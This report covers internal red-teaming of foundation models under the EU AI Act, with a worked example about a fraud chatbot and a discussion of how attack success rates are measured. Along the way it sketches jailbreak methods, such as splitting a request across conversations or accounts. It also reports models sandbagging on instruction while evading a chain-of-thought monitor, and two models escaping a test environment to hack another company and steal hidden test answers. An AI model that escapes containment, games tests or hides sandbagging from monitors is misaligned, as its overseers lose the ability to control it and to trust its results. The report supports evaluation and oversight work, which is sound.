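# Internal red-teaming of foundation models: who designs the protocol and how results are reported to authorities

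## What internal red-teaming is and why authorities want the results

In internal red-teaming, an AI developer tests its own model by attacking it. Employees, contractors or automated programs try to make the model produce something harmful, to get round its safeguards, or to bring out an ability that ordinary use would not show, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The developer uses the findings to repair the model and to decide whether to release it. Since August 2025, European Union law has required the companies behind the most capable models to do this testing. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, and the results now also serve as evidence for a public authority.

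### The models in question

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can use for many tasks. *Under the radar* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of how companies and governments test such models, gives text synthesis, image manipulation and audio generation as examples. Developers can build hundreds of applications on one model, so a single fault in it can spread to all of them.

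EU law calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". The legal definition requires the model to show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore offers a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to make the model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The "provider" is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider is usually the developer, so this report uses the two words interchangeably.

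The red-teaming duty applies only to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, and may use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Releasing a model as open source exempts its provider from some duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

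The European Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), Commission guidance lists four: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

### From war games to language models

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, follow the writer Micah Zenko in tracing red-teaming to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church established a "Devil's Advocate" to interrogate nominees for sainthood. The colour came later, and accounts of its origin differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy.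 Gillespie and colleagues credit the US military with the term and say the red referred to the Soviet Union. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date formal American use to as early as the 1960s. These accounts are compatible if the colours came from the Prussian game and the name from the Cold War.

The practice spread to computer security soon afterwards. According to the CyberWire's *red teaming (noun)*, the US Air Force contracted James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system, and his 1972 report described a method for penetrating such systems. Majumdar and colleagues begin their account of red-teaming in computer security about a decade later, with the red teams of the US National Security Agency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government also set up a different kind of red team to challenge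 the assumptions in plans, because the inquiry into the attacks had found that agencies failed to connect evidence they already held.

Red-teaming moved to AI in stages. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended it for AI technologies generally and named AI-enabled hacking and attacks on machine-learning systems as the most promising places to start. Anthropic, a developer, later recruited several hundred crowdworkers, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That summer, over 2,000 volunteers attacked a range of models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In October, a US presidential order, since rescinded, officially defined AI red-teaming.

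*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events to outline how most red-teaming exercises work. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers and gives them access to the system. The group tries to elicit undesirable behaviour, mostly by typing prompts or generating them with a program. The organiser then analyses the evidence to fix the model and test later ones.

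Practitioners disagree about whether all of this should be called red-teaming. A cybersecurity specialist told Singh and colleagues that people in that field say of tests for fairness or transparency, "that's not really red-teaming". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming and argues that each field lacks skills the other has. Majumdar and colleagues object that developers have kept the attacks but stopped questioning the plan. They say developers test a finished model and seldom ask whether the project was sound or how the model will behave inside a real product.

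The dispute over what "red-teaming" means matters because the term carries legal and commercial weight. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and found that the goals ranged from specific national-security risks to any "harmful" output. The teams were hand-picked experts, crowdworkers, or other language models, and some developers ran one round while others ran several. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2023 workshop for the UK government, whose participants also found the term "loosely used" and wanted a shared vocabulary before anything else. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" its model unless they also know what the team attacked, with what resources, and for how long.

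### How it differs from benchmarks, uplift studies and audits

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a run of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that there are none. A homeowner who asks a friend to try to get into the house without a key is commissioning a red team. The friend may discover that the bathroom window does not latch. If the friend fails, the homeowner has learned only that this person did not get in that afternoon with those tools.

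In a benchmark, every model answers the same kind of question and gets a score, which makes models easy to compare. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that developers may train a model on the questions later used to assess it. Benchmark questions are also fixed, so unlike a human attacker's, they don't change in response to the model's answers.

Human uplift studies measure how much a tool helps people complete a task. Suppose twenty novices each have to assemble a wardrobe, ten with only the printed leaflet and ten with a telephone helpline as well. The difference in how many finish is the uplift from the helpline. In an AI study, the model replaces the helpline, and researchers test whether it brings a novice closer to doing serious harm than books and search engines already would. A red team can establish that a model will give dangerous instructions, but an uplift study is needed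 to find out whether a beginner could use them.

An audit checks conduct against a rule or a record. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who believe they are being audited share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is a problem for any law that requires red-team results to be reported. Red-teaming depends on candour between the attackers and the people who built the model, and they may be less candid if they expect a regulator to read the notes.

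These methods overlap in practice, and a developer's report often mixes them. EU law requires "model evaluation", which must include adversarial testing (the law's term for red-teaming).

### Internal and external red-teaming

Whether red-teaming is internal depends more on who directs it than on who employs the testers. Outside specialists tested GPT-4, but OpenAI recruited them and ran the exercise, so the work was internal. In external red-teaming, an organisation independent of the developer chooses its own attacks and reaches its own conclusions, though it needs the developer's permission to access the model before release.

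Internal teams know how the model works, can start testing during development, and can more easily work on versions without the usual safeguards, which is the most direct way to see what the model can do. However, Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research arm, note that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment and that confidentiality agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. Many employees also have little training outside their technical field, and the harms engineers think of first may not be the ones that matter most to other people.

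### The duty in EU law, and the people it involves

The central text is Article 55 of the AI Act. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

*Recital 114*, as published by the European Commission, adds two points. (A recital is an introductory passage that guides the reading of a law without creating duties of its own.) Providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and they may carry out adversarial testing, as appropriate, "through internal or independent external testing". The legislators therefore envisaged that a provider might rely on its own staff for this testing.

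Article 55 does not state who should supply the "standardised protocols". A protocol is the written plan of a test. It sets out what the team will test and on which version of the model, who will do it and with how much effort, how they will score the outcome and what they will record. "Standardised" suggests a text that several companies share. Surveys from the time show that no such text existed when the Council adopted the Act in May 2024. Paragraph 2 only partly fills the gap. Providers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised European standard appears, and those that follow neither must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The current Code of Practice contains rules on testing, but someone still has to write the tests themselves.

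Several parties have a hand in the answer:

- The developer builds the model, tests it and owes the legal duty.
- The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the Act.
- The scientific panel, a group of independent experts under the chairmanship of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model deserves the systemic-risk label.
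- External evaluators, which may be companies, non-profit groups or government institutes, test models that they did not build.
- Standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with one enjoys a presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers.

### Why the authority depends on the developer's tests

The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models itself, but it cannot replace the developers' own testing, even if it distrusts that testing.

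One obstacle is access, because a frontier model usually runs on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders see only as much of it as the developer or the law allows. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before enforcement began. Another obstacle is staffing. The same report put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people, for all providers and all four risks. By the autumn the figure was about 40, and the technical expertise for enforcement was still being built, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

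Timing may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Testing is most valuable before release, when the developer can still hold the model back, but the developer is often the only party that has the model then. The law is also weaker at this stage, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment during an evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the hidden answers to the test. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Uuk notes that it was unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing done before a model's release. Recital 114 nevertheless calls for evaluation during that period, so the authority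 has to rely largely on documents to judge the work afterwards, without having been able to observe it.

The company that writes those documents gains from a good result. A reassuring report lets it release on schedule, while an alarming one can mean delay, expensive repairs and questions from the authority. This incentive matters even if nobody falsifies anything, because developers can choose strategically which evaluations to run, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that developers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that reports rarely present these as decisions. A team that gave up after two days can truthfully write that it found no serious weakness, and so can a team that gave up after two months.

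Developers do have strong commercial reasons to find faults, since business customers want products that behave consistently. Gillespie and colleagues think the first company to "tame" its models could capture the market. But this incentive encourages developers to find and fix faults quietly, and gives them much less reason to report them. It is also weakest for the dangers the EU law covers, such as a biological attack, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

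The case for having companies test their own models is stronger than the case for trusting the results they report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders about the Act. The signatories argued that its most demanding obligations rely on providers' statements about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The value of the answers will depend on who designs the test, who checks it, and what the authority receives and does with it.

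## How a developer runs an internal red-team exercise

Every choice in a red-team protocol, from the adversary the team imitates to how it grades outputs, can change what the exercise finds. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the EU's rules for these choices in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to evaluate each systemic risk they have identified, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and lists red-teaming as one option. Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for the full assessment that a developer must complete before release. Quick automated checks during development do not have to meet this standard.

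The standard combines internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting where the team ran it. This requires enough attempts, repeated runs and a check for software faults. A test has external validity if its result fairly indicates how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. Red-teamers have to trade these off, because a fixed list of prompts is easy to reproduce but unlike a real attack.

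Consider an invented developer, Larkfield, that is about to release a chatbot and wants to know whether it would help people commit fraud.

### Choosing the scenario and the adversary

Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 products, starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that teams that start from attack techniques are less likely to find weaknesses that matter in the real world. OpenAI pairs each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give this question in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They describe exercises with outside experts, but much of their method works equally well for an internal team.

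Larkfield answers that the risk is bank customers losing their savings to a gang of four who phone people and pretend to be bank staff. The gang cannot program, but it has a few thousand euros and can spend several weeks on the attempt.

Under Measure 2.2 of the Code, a developer writes scenarios for each systemic risk and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. Fraud is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Larkfield would have to test for it only if its own analysis showed that the fraud could reach a systemic scale, or if the fraud amounted to "harmful manipulation", one of those four risks, which includes deceiving large populations. Some developers test for fraud anyway. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor when it can take actions for the user.

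Appendix 3.2 requires the team to be as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the scenario, so a developer that imagines a clumsy attacker sets itself an easier test. The same model can also pass against one adversary and fail against another. OpenAI's safety testing document for Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), treats the model as able to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat, but not as able to help an expert create a new one. Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also included "low-expertise actors", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

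Developers have little hard evidence to guide their choice of scenarios. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff drew their weapons scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. They called their estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

### Choosing the version of the model

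A developer usually has several versions of the same model. One may follow almost any instruction, another may refuse dangerous requests, and the finished product may add filters that block what the model fails to refuse. Ahmad and colleagues describe what a team gains and loses from testing each version.

| Version tested | What the test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's early abilities, in time to influence further training | How the product will behave; a model this raw can also be hard to use and so seem less able than it is |
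| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses as intended | Whether the remaining safeguards would catch what it fails to refuse |
| Before release, with model and system safeguards | Whether the safeguards work together | Whether account bans and other enforcement would stop a persistent attacker |
| After release | How the whole product performs in use | Nothing about the product itself, but users already have access |

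The Code effectively calls for at least two of these. Appendix 3.4 gives the team access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Appendix 3.3 requires testing the safeguards, including under attack.

Results can differ greatly between versions of the same model. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests to build a working demonstration of a software flaw. It completed 2.4% of them with standard safeguards and 92% in a configuration for vetted security professionals.

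Anthropic sells the two versions under different names. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. The card for the previous pair, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, shows why testers need to know which version they have. In tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far above the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detected the hacking requests and passed them to that model. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would have learned mostly about its filters, and almost nothing about the model behind them.

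The model's settings also matter, because many models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning setting, which the company says reflects the vast majority of use, and capability tests run at the highest. Testing safety at the lowest setting makes sense for estimating what an average user will encounter, but an attacker may well choose another setting.

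The team also has to test the right snapshot, because developers keep changing a model until release and results from an earlier snapshot may not apply to the released version. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

Larkfield tests a helpful-only version and the finished chatbot. The helpful-only version writes a complete telephone script and coaches the caller on what to say when a customer hesitates. The finished chatbot refuses when a tester asks for the same thing directly. If Larkfield tested only the finished chatbot, it might conclude that the model lacked the skill.

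### Assembling the team

Appendix 3.4 of the Code calls for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It suggests members could show they are qualified with a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published test they designed that other researchers have reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in a relevant field. The developer decides the team's size but must provide "adequate staffing".

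The right mix of expertise depends on the product. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI prioritised scientific and cybersecurity expertise for GPT-4 but paid more attention to misinformation and bias for its image generator, DALL-E 3. Language also matters. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safeguards carried over surprisingly well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that they would do so for languages with less training text.

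The Code also calls for the team to have access, as appropriate, to the model's internal calculations and to its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. The team should get relevant information such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, training data and past test results. For much of its work on Astra, OpenAI let its red-teamers read the chain of thought and the internal rules behind the safeguards, so they could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one.

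Outsiders might need far longer to find a weakness that a team with this privileged access has found. If the team finds nothing, that is more reassuring than if people who could see only the chatbot's replies had found nothing.

Larkfield assigns two engineers, two experienced testers and a former bank fraud investigator. The engineers had planned to test whether the chatbot would write a scam script. The investigator tells them that scripts are easy to find and that gangs lose most victims when the victims start asking questions. The team therefore tests instead whether the chatbot will coach a scammer through those questions in real time.

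### Setting the budget

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and test methods. Those four weeks include designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results, so only half of that time may be left for the attacks. The Code also calls for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. It does not set a minimum number of attempts.

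Developers publish figures for their red-teaming effort, but these are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat safeguards across many prohibited requests. A GPU-hour here is an hour of work by one Nvidia A100 chip, or the equivalent. For the later Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours, roughly 23 years of work for a single chip. The lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI made less effort, because it covers only one measured portion of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking programs, which OpenAI says have also become more efficient.

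Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 are in attempts and human hours, and come mainly from bug bounties, in which a company rewards people who find faults. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic first had its own red team attack the filters extensively, then opened the bounty to outsiders. The public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only for particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The public bounty averaged about 100 attempts an hour, which suggests that many were very short or automated. Neither these figures nor OpenAI's GPU-hours show how many skilled people spent a full week on the problem.

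Stopping a red-team exercise early can reverse its finding. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents working in parallel. Internal experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. The model achieved its first working attack after 29 hours, so a team with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. The experts then discovered that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without that second run, nobody would have known whether the attack worked on the browser people use.

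Larkfield allows the full 20 business days: six to prepare, ten to attack and four to grade. Repairs will need extra time.

### Attacking by hand and by machine

Human testers usually begin with simple methods. They may invent an innocent reason for a request, ask the model to play a role, split a prohibited task into harmless-looking parts, or switch to another language or format. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these methods often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, which take more resources and usually require full access to the model. In one Microsoft test, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the instructions arrived in an image, so testing with text alone would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

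The tools connected to a model can matter as much as the model itself. When Microsoft examined whether a language model could run telephone scams, testers bypassed its safeguards and connected it to speech software so that it could listen and reply aloud. This produced a proof of concept for an automated scammer, but did not measure how many people would fall for it. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to match the tools that the model will have in its expected use.

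Automation lets a team run more attacks than it could by hand. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free toolkit, generates variations on a prompt, carries out multi-step attacks and scores the replies. A team can also repeat an attack to estimate how often it works, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Google says on its *Responsibility & Safety* page that its internal Gemini team "constantly attacks Gemini" by automated means and uses the results to protect the model against malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

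Automated red-teaming is weakened by developers' use of attacking programs to train their models as well. A model may learn to resist the attacks one program tends to use without becoming much safer against other attackers. OpenAI tried to check for this by taking half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking program it had kept out of Astra's training.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, involves more than getting past refusals. The Code lists several methods, including more computing time, better tools and further training. It also requires developers to minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In a test of sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection,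 a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of them in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, so a low score from a model of this kind is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability.

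At Larkfield, the testers hold 400 conversations by hand and a program runs 30,000 variations. Every direct request fails. On the eighth day of attacks, one tester gets the coaching by splitting it across several conversations, none of which looks suspicious alone. The automated runs missed this because the engineers had set them up to attack within a single conversation.

### Testing for the unexpected

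Measure 3.2 of the Code requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities, because a team that tests only its own scenarios can miss dangers it did not anticipate.

OpenAI often gives its outside testers open-ended instructions for this purpose, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. While testing the speech features of GPT-4o, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A list of forbidden requests would not have helped, because the users had done nothing wrong.

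Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that teams should imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, and that harmful output is probably worse when someone triggers it by accident. For example, Microsoft's testers have played people in distress asking a chatbot for advice.

Larkfield leaves one tester free to explore. She plays a bank customer who has just had a worrying call and asks the chatbot whether the call was genuine. The chatbot assures her that it was. This fault goes into the results only because she had no assigned task. It could cost customers more than the coaching would, even though no criminal has used the chatbot and none of Larkfield's fraud filters is triggered.

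### Grading the outputs

After the attacks, the team has to decide which outputs count as harmful. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI compares each example with its existing policies and, if none applies, considers whether to write a new one. The exercise can therefore change the standard the developer uses to judge the outputs.

Large exercises produce too many outputs for people to read, so developers often use another language model to grade them. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that this works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they relied on human experts.

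Even experts may be unable to judge an output without its context. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* points out that security professionals legitimately break into systems for work, and that they differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have authorisation. For Fable 5, Anthropic expected to block such actions until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be legitimate. A grader applying that policy would record a safeguard failure for some outputs that a professional could lawfully use.

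How a developer scores refusals can decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. Counting all of those as correct raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI used this higher figure to judge the model. This is the cautious choice because it assumes Astra could have answered all of those questions correctly. The true figure probably lies between the two.

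Larkfield's automated grader marks 500 replies as harmful. The investigator reads them and decides that only 120 would help the gang. Most of the rest resemble the warnings that banks send to customers. She also samples the replies that the grader passed and finds nine dangerous ones, which give polite, ordinary advice on keeping someone on the telephone. The safeguards therefore failed about 500 times by the grader's count and about 130 times by hers.

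### Repairing and retesting

At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams repair them. A repair may be more safety training, a new filter or tighter limits on who can use the model. Appendix 3.3 of the Code then requires tests of whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests must be. Larkfield already knows that the underlying model can coach a fraudster, so its release decision depends almost entirely on its safeguards.

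The simplest retest, which developers call regression testing, repeats the old attacks. It is necessary but can be falsely reassuring. When OpenAI repeated known jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards in place, it found no material decline, and systematic variations on them produced no successful attacks on its benchmark. But searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that the retest had missed, and these drew out help with exploiting software flaws. OpenAI then added further protections and continued testing.

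OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those tests, but it doesn't show how Astra would fare against an untried technique.

Repairs can also make a model less useful. In OpenAI's biology tests, safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, but the score for avoiding refusals of harmless requests fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. A retest that used only dangerous prompts would have missed that decline.

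Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles". Similarly, if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the Code requires the developer to hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat risk identification, analysis and the decision on acceptability.

A developer can keep testing with useful attacks after the exercise ends. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers, used GPT-4 to generate many more like them, and turned the collection into an automated test. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this because human red-teaming is slow and expensive, though such a test covers only the kinds of attack people have already found.

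Larkfield trains its chatbot on the failed conversations, teaches it never to vouch for a caller, and adds a filter that examines all of a user's recent conversations together. The old attacks now fail, but a tester who knows how the filter works gets the coaching again by spreading the same requests across several accounts. Meanwhile, a bank's training department can no longer get help with a fraud-awareness course. Larkfield has to do another round, though it could have declared the problem solved if it had only repeated the first test.

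### Keeping the record

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers to record the prompt, the reply, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for the severity rating. To make a result reproducible, the developer also needs to keep the exact model version, the settings, the test software and the elicitation methods. Much of what the developer later reports to the AI Office has to come from these records.

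Good records also let a developer correct its own mistakes. In the changelog to its Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had described a grading change that it had not yet applied to the runs behind its published scores. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test. Both errors were outside red-teaming, but similar ones could easily occur there, and finding them requires knowing exactly what the team ran.

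A developer may be able to repeat a test that nobody else can. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 card, and that some of the headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. The Code defines reproducibility as allowing "other researchers and engineers" to validate a result. It suggests that a developer could show this by, for example, securely giving the AI Office the test data, code and methods, which would not require publishing them.

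The record should also include the failed attacks and the reason for stopping. Larkfield could truthfully report from its first-round log that its chatbot had refused every direct request for help with fraud, or that five people had obtained that help on their eighth day of trying.

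## What a red-team result measures

Of the 500 replies that Larkfield's grader marked as harmful, 480 came from the program's 30,000 automated attempts and 20 from the testers' 400 manual conversations. The usual summary of such a result is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the prohibited output or action. The program's rate is 1.6%. A regulator would want to know whether that is low enough and whether a competitor's model did better, but can't tell either from the percentage alone.

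*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each must estimate its quantity accurately ("measurement validity"). The paper's medical example of an invalid comparison is calling a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. It finds that red-teaming studies often make comparisons of this kind.

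### Counting attempts and counting goals

Published success rates often count the attacker's goals instead of individual attempts. Suppose Larkfield's program tried 300 variations on each of 100 fraud requests and got 480 harmful replies, all from 40 of those requests. Larkfield could truthfully report a success rate of 1.6% of attempts or 40% of goals.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

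| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Larkfield's gang has weeks to keep trying and may need to succeed only once, so the success rate per goal is a better measure of its chances. The rate per attempt is more useful for harm that an ordinary user might trigger by accident.

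An attack can look far stronger than another if it gets many tries at each request and the other gets only one. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own attack on the open model Llama 2 and 31% for an established method. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies to each harmful request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. For the established method, they generated only one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

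Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeating a request succeeds without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model and collected 50 replies to each, with the model's word choice set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for a single reply to the plain requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two teams used different graders, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, much of an elaborate jailbreak's apparent power may come from the number of tries.

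The same problem can arise within one developer's report. OpenAI tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. It reported a success rate of 0.21% for attacks in its internal test and an estimated 8.5% for 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools. These rates are not directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks and the first rate is an average per query, while the second is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. A better comparison for the 8.5% is the 27.0% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks, although OpenAI specifies only for Astra that the safeguards were on.

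### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. In practice, neither is usually true.

Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. Suppose an attacker tries 100 different requests once each on two models, and each model complies with one on average. Model A has a 1% chance of complying with each request on every try, while Model B always complies with one particular request and never with the other 99. If the attacker tries every request 100 times, about 63 requests can be expected to succeed at least once on Model A, but only one on Model B. Putting an average rate into the formula treats every model like Model A, so it exaggerates the effect of repetition whenever some requests are easier than others.

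Chouldechova and colleagues saw how much this spread matters when they varied the randomness setting on Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small chance per try, which makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

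Attackers can also learn from refusals. When they do, their chance of success rises from one attempt to the next, and the formula underestimates the danger. The formula can also overestimate the danger, because repeating a prompt gains nothing if the model's settings make it give the same reply every time, and a developer may close an attacker's account after a few suspicious requests.

In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI measures repeated attacks directly instead of using the formula. The attacking programs adjust their strategy over several turns based on Astra's answers. When they are allowed n attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

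### The choice of prompts and the definition of success

A high success rate may mean only that the requests were harmless. One study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the study's 160 "harmful" requests and closely examined ten about political activities. OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten and clearly allowed answering two, and the other seven were borderline. Elsewhere in the 160, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps and another asking how subscriptions to adult websites work.

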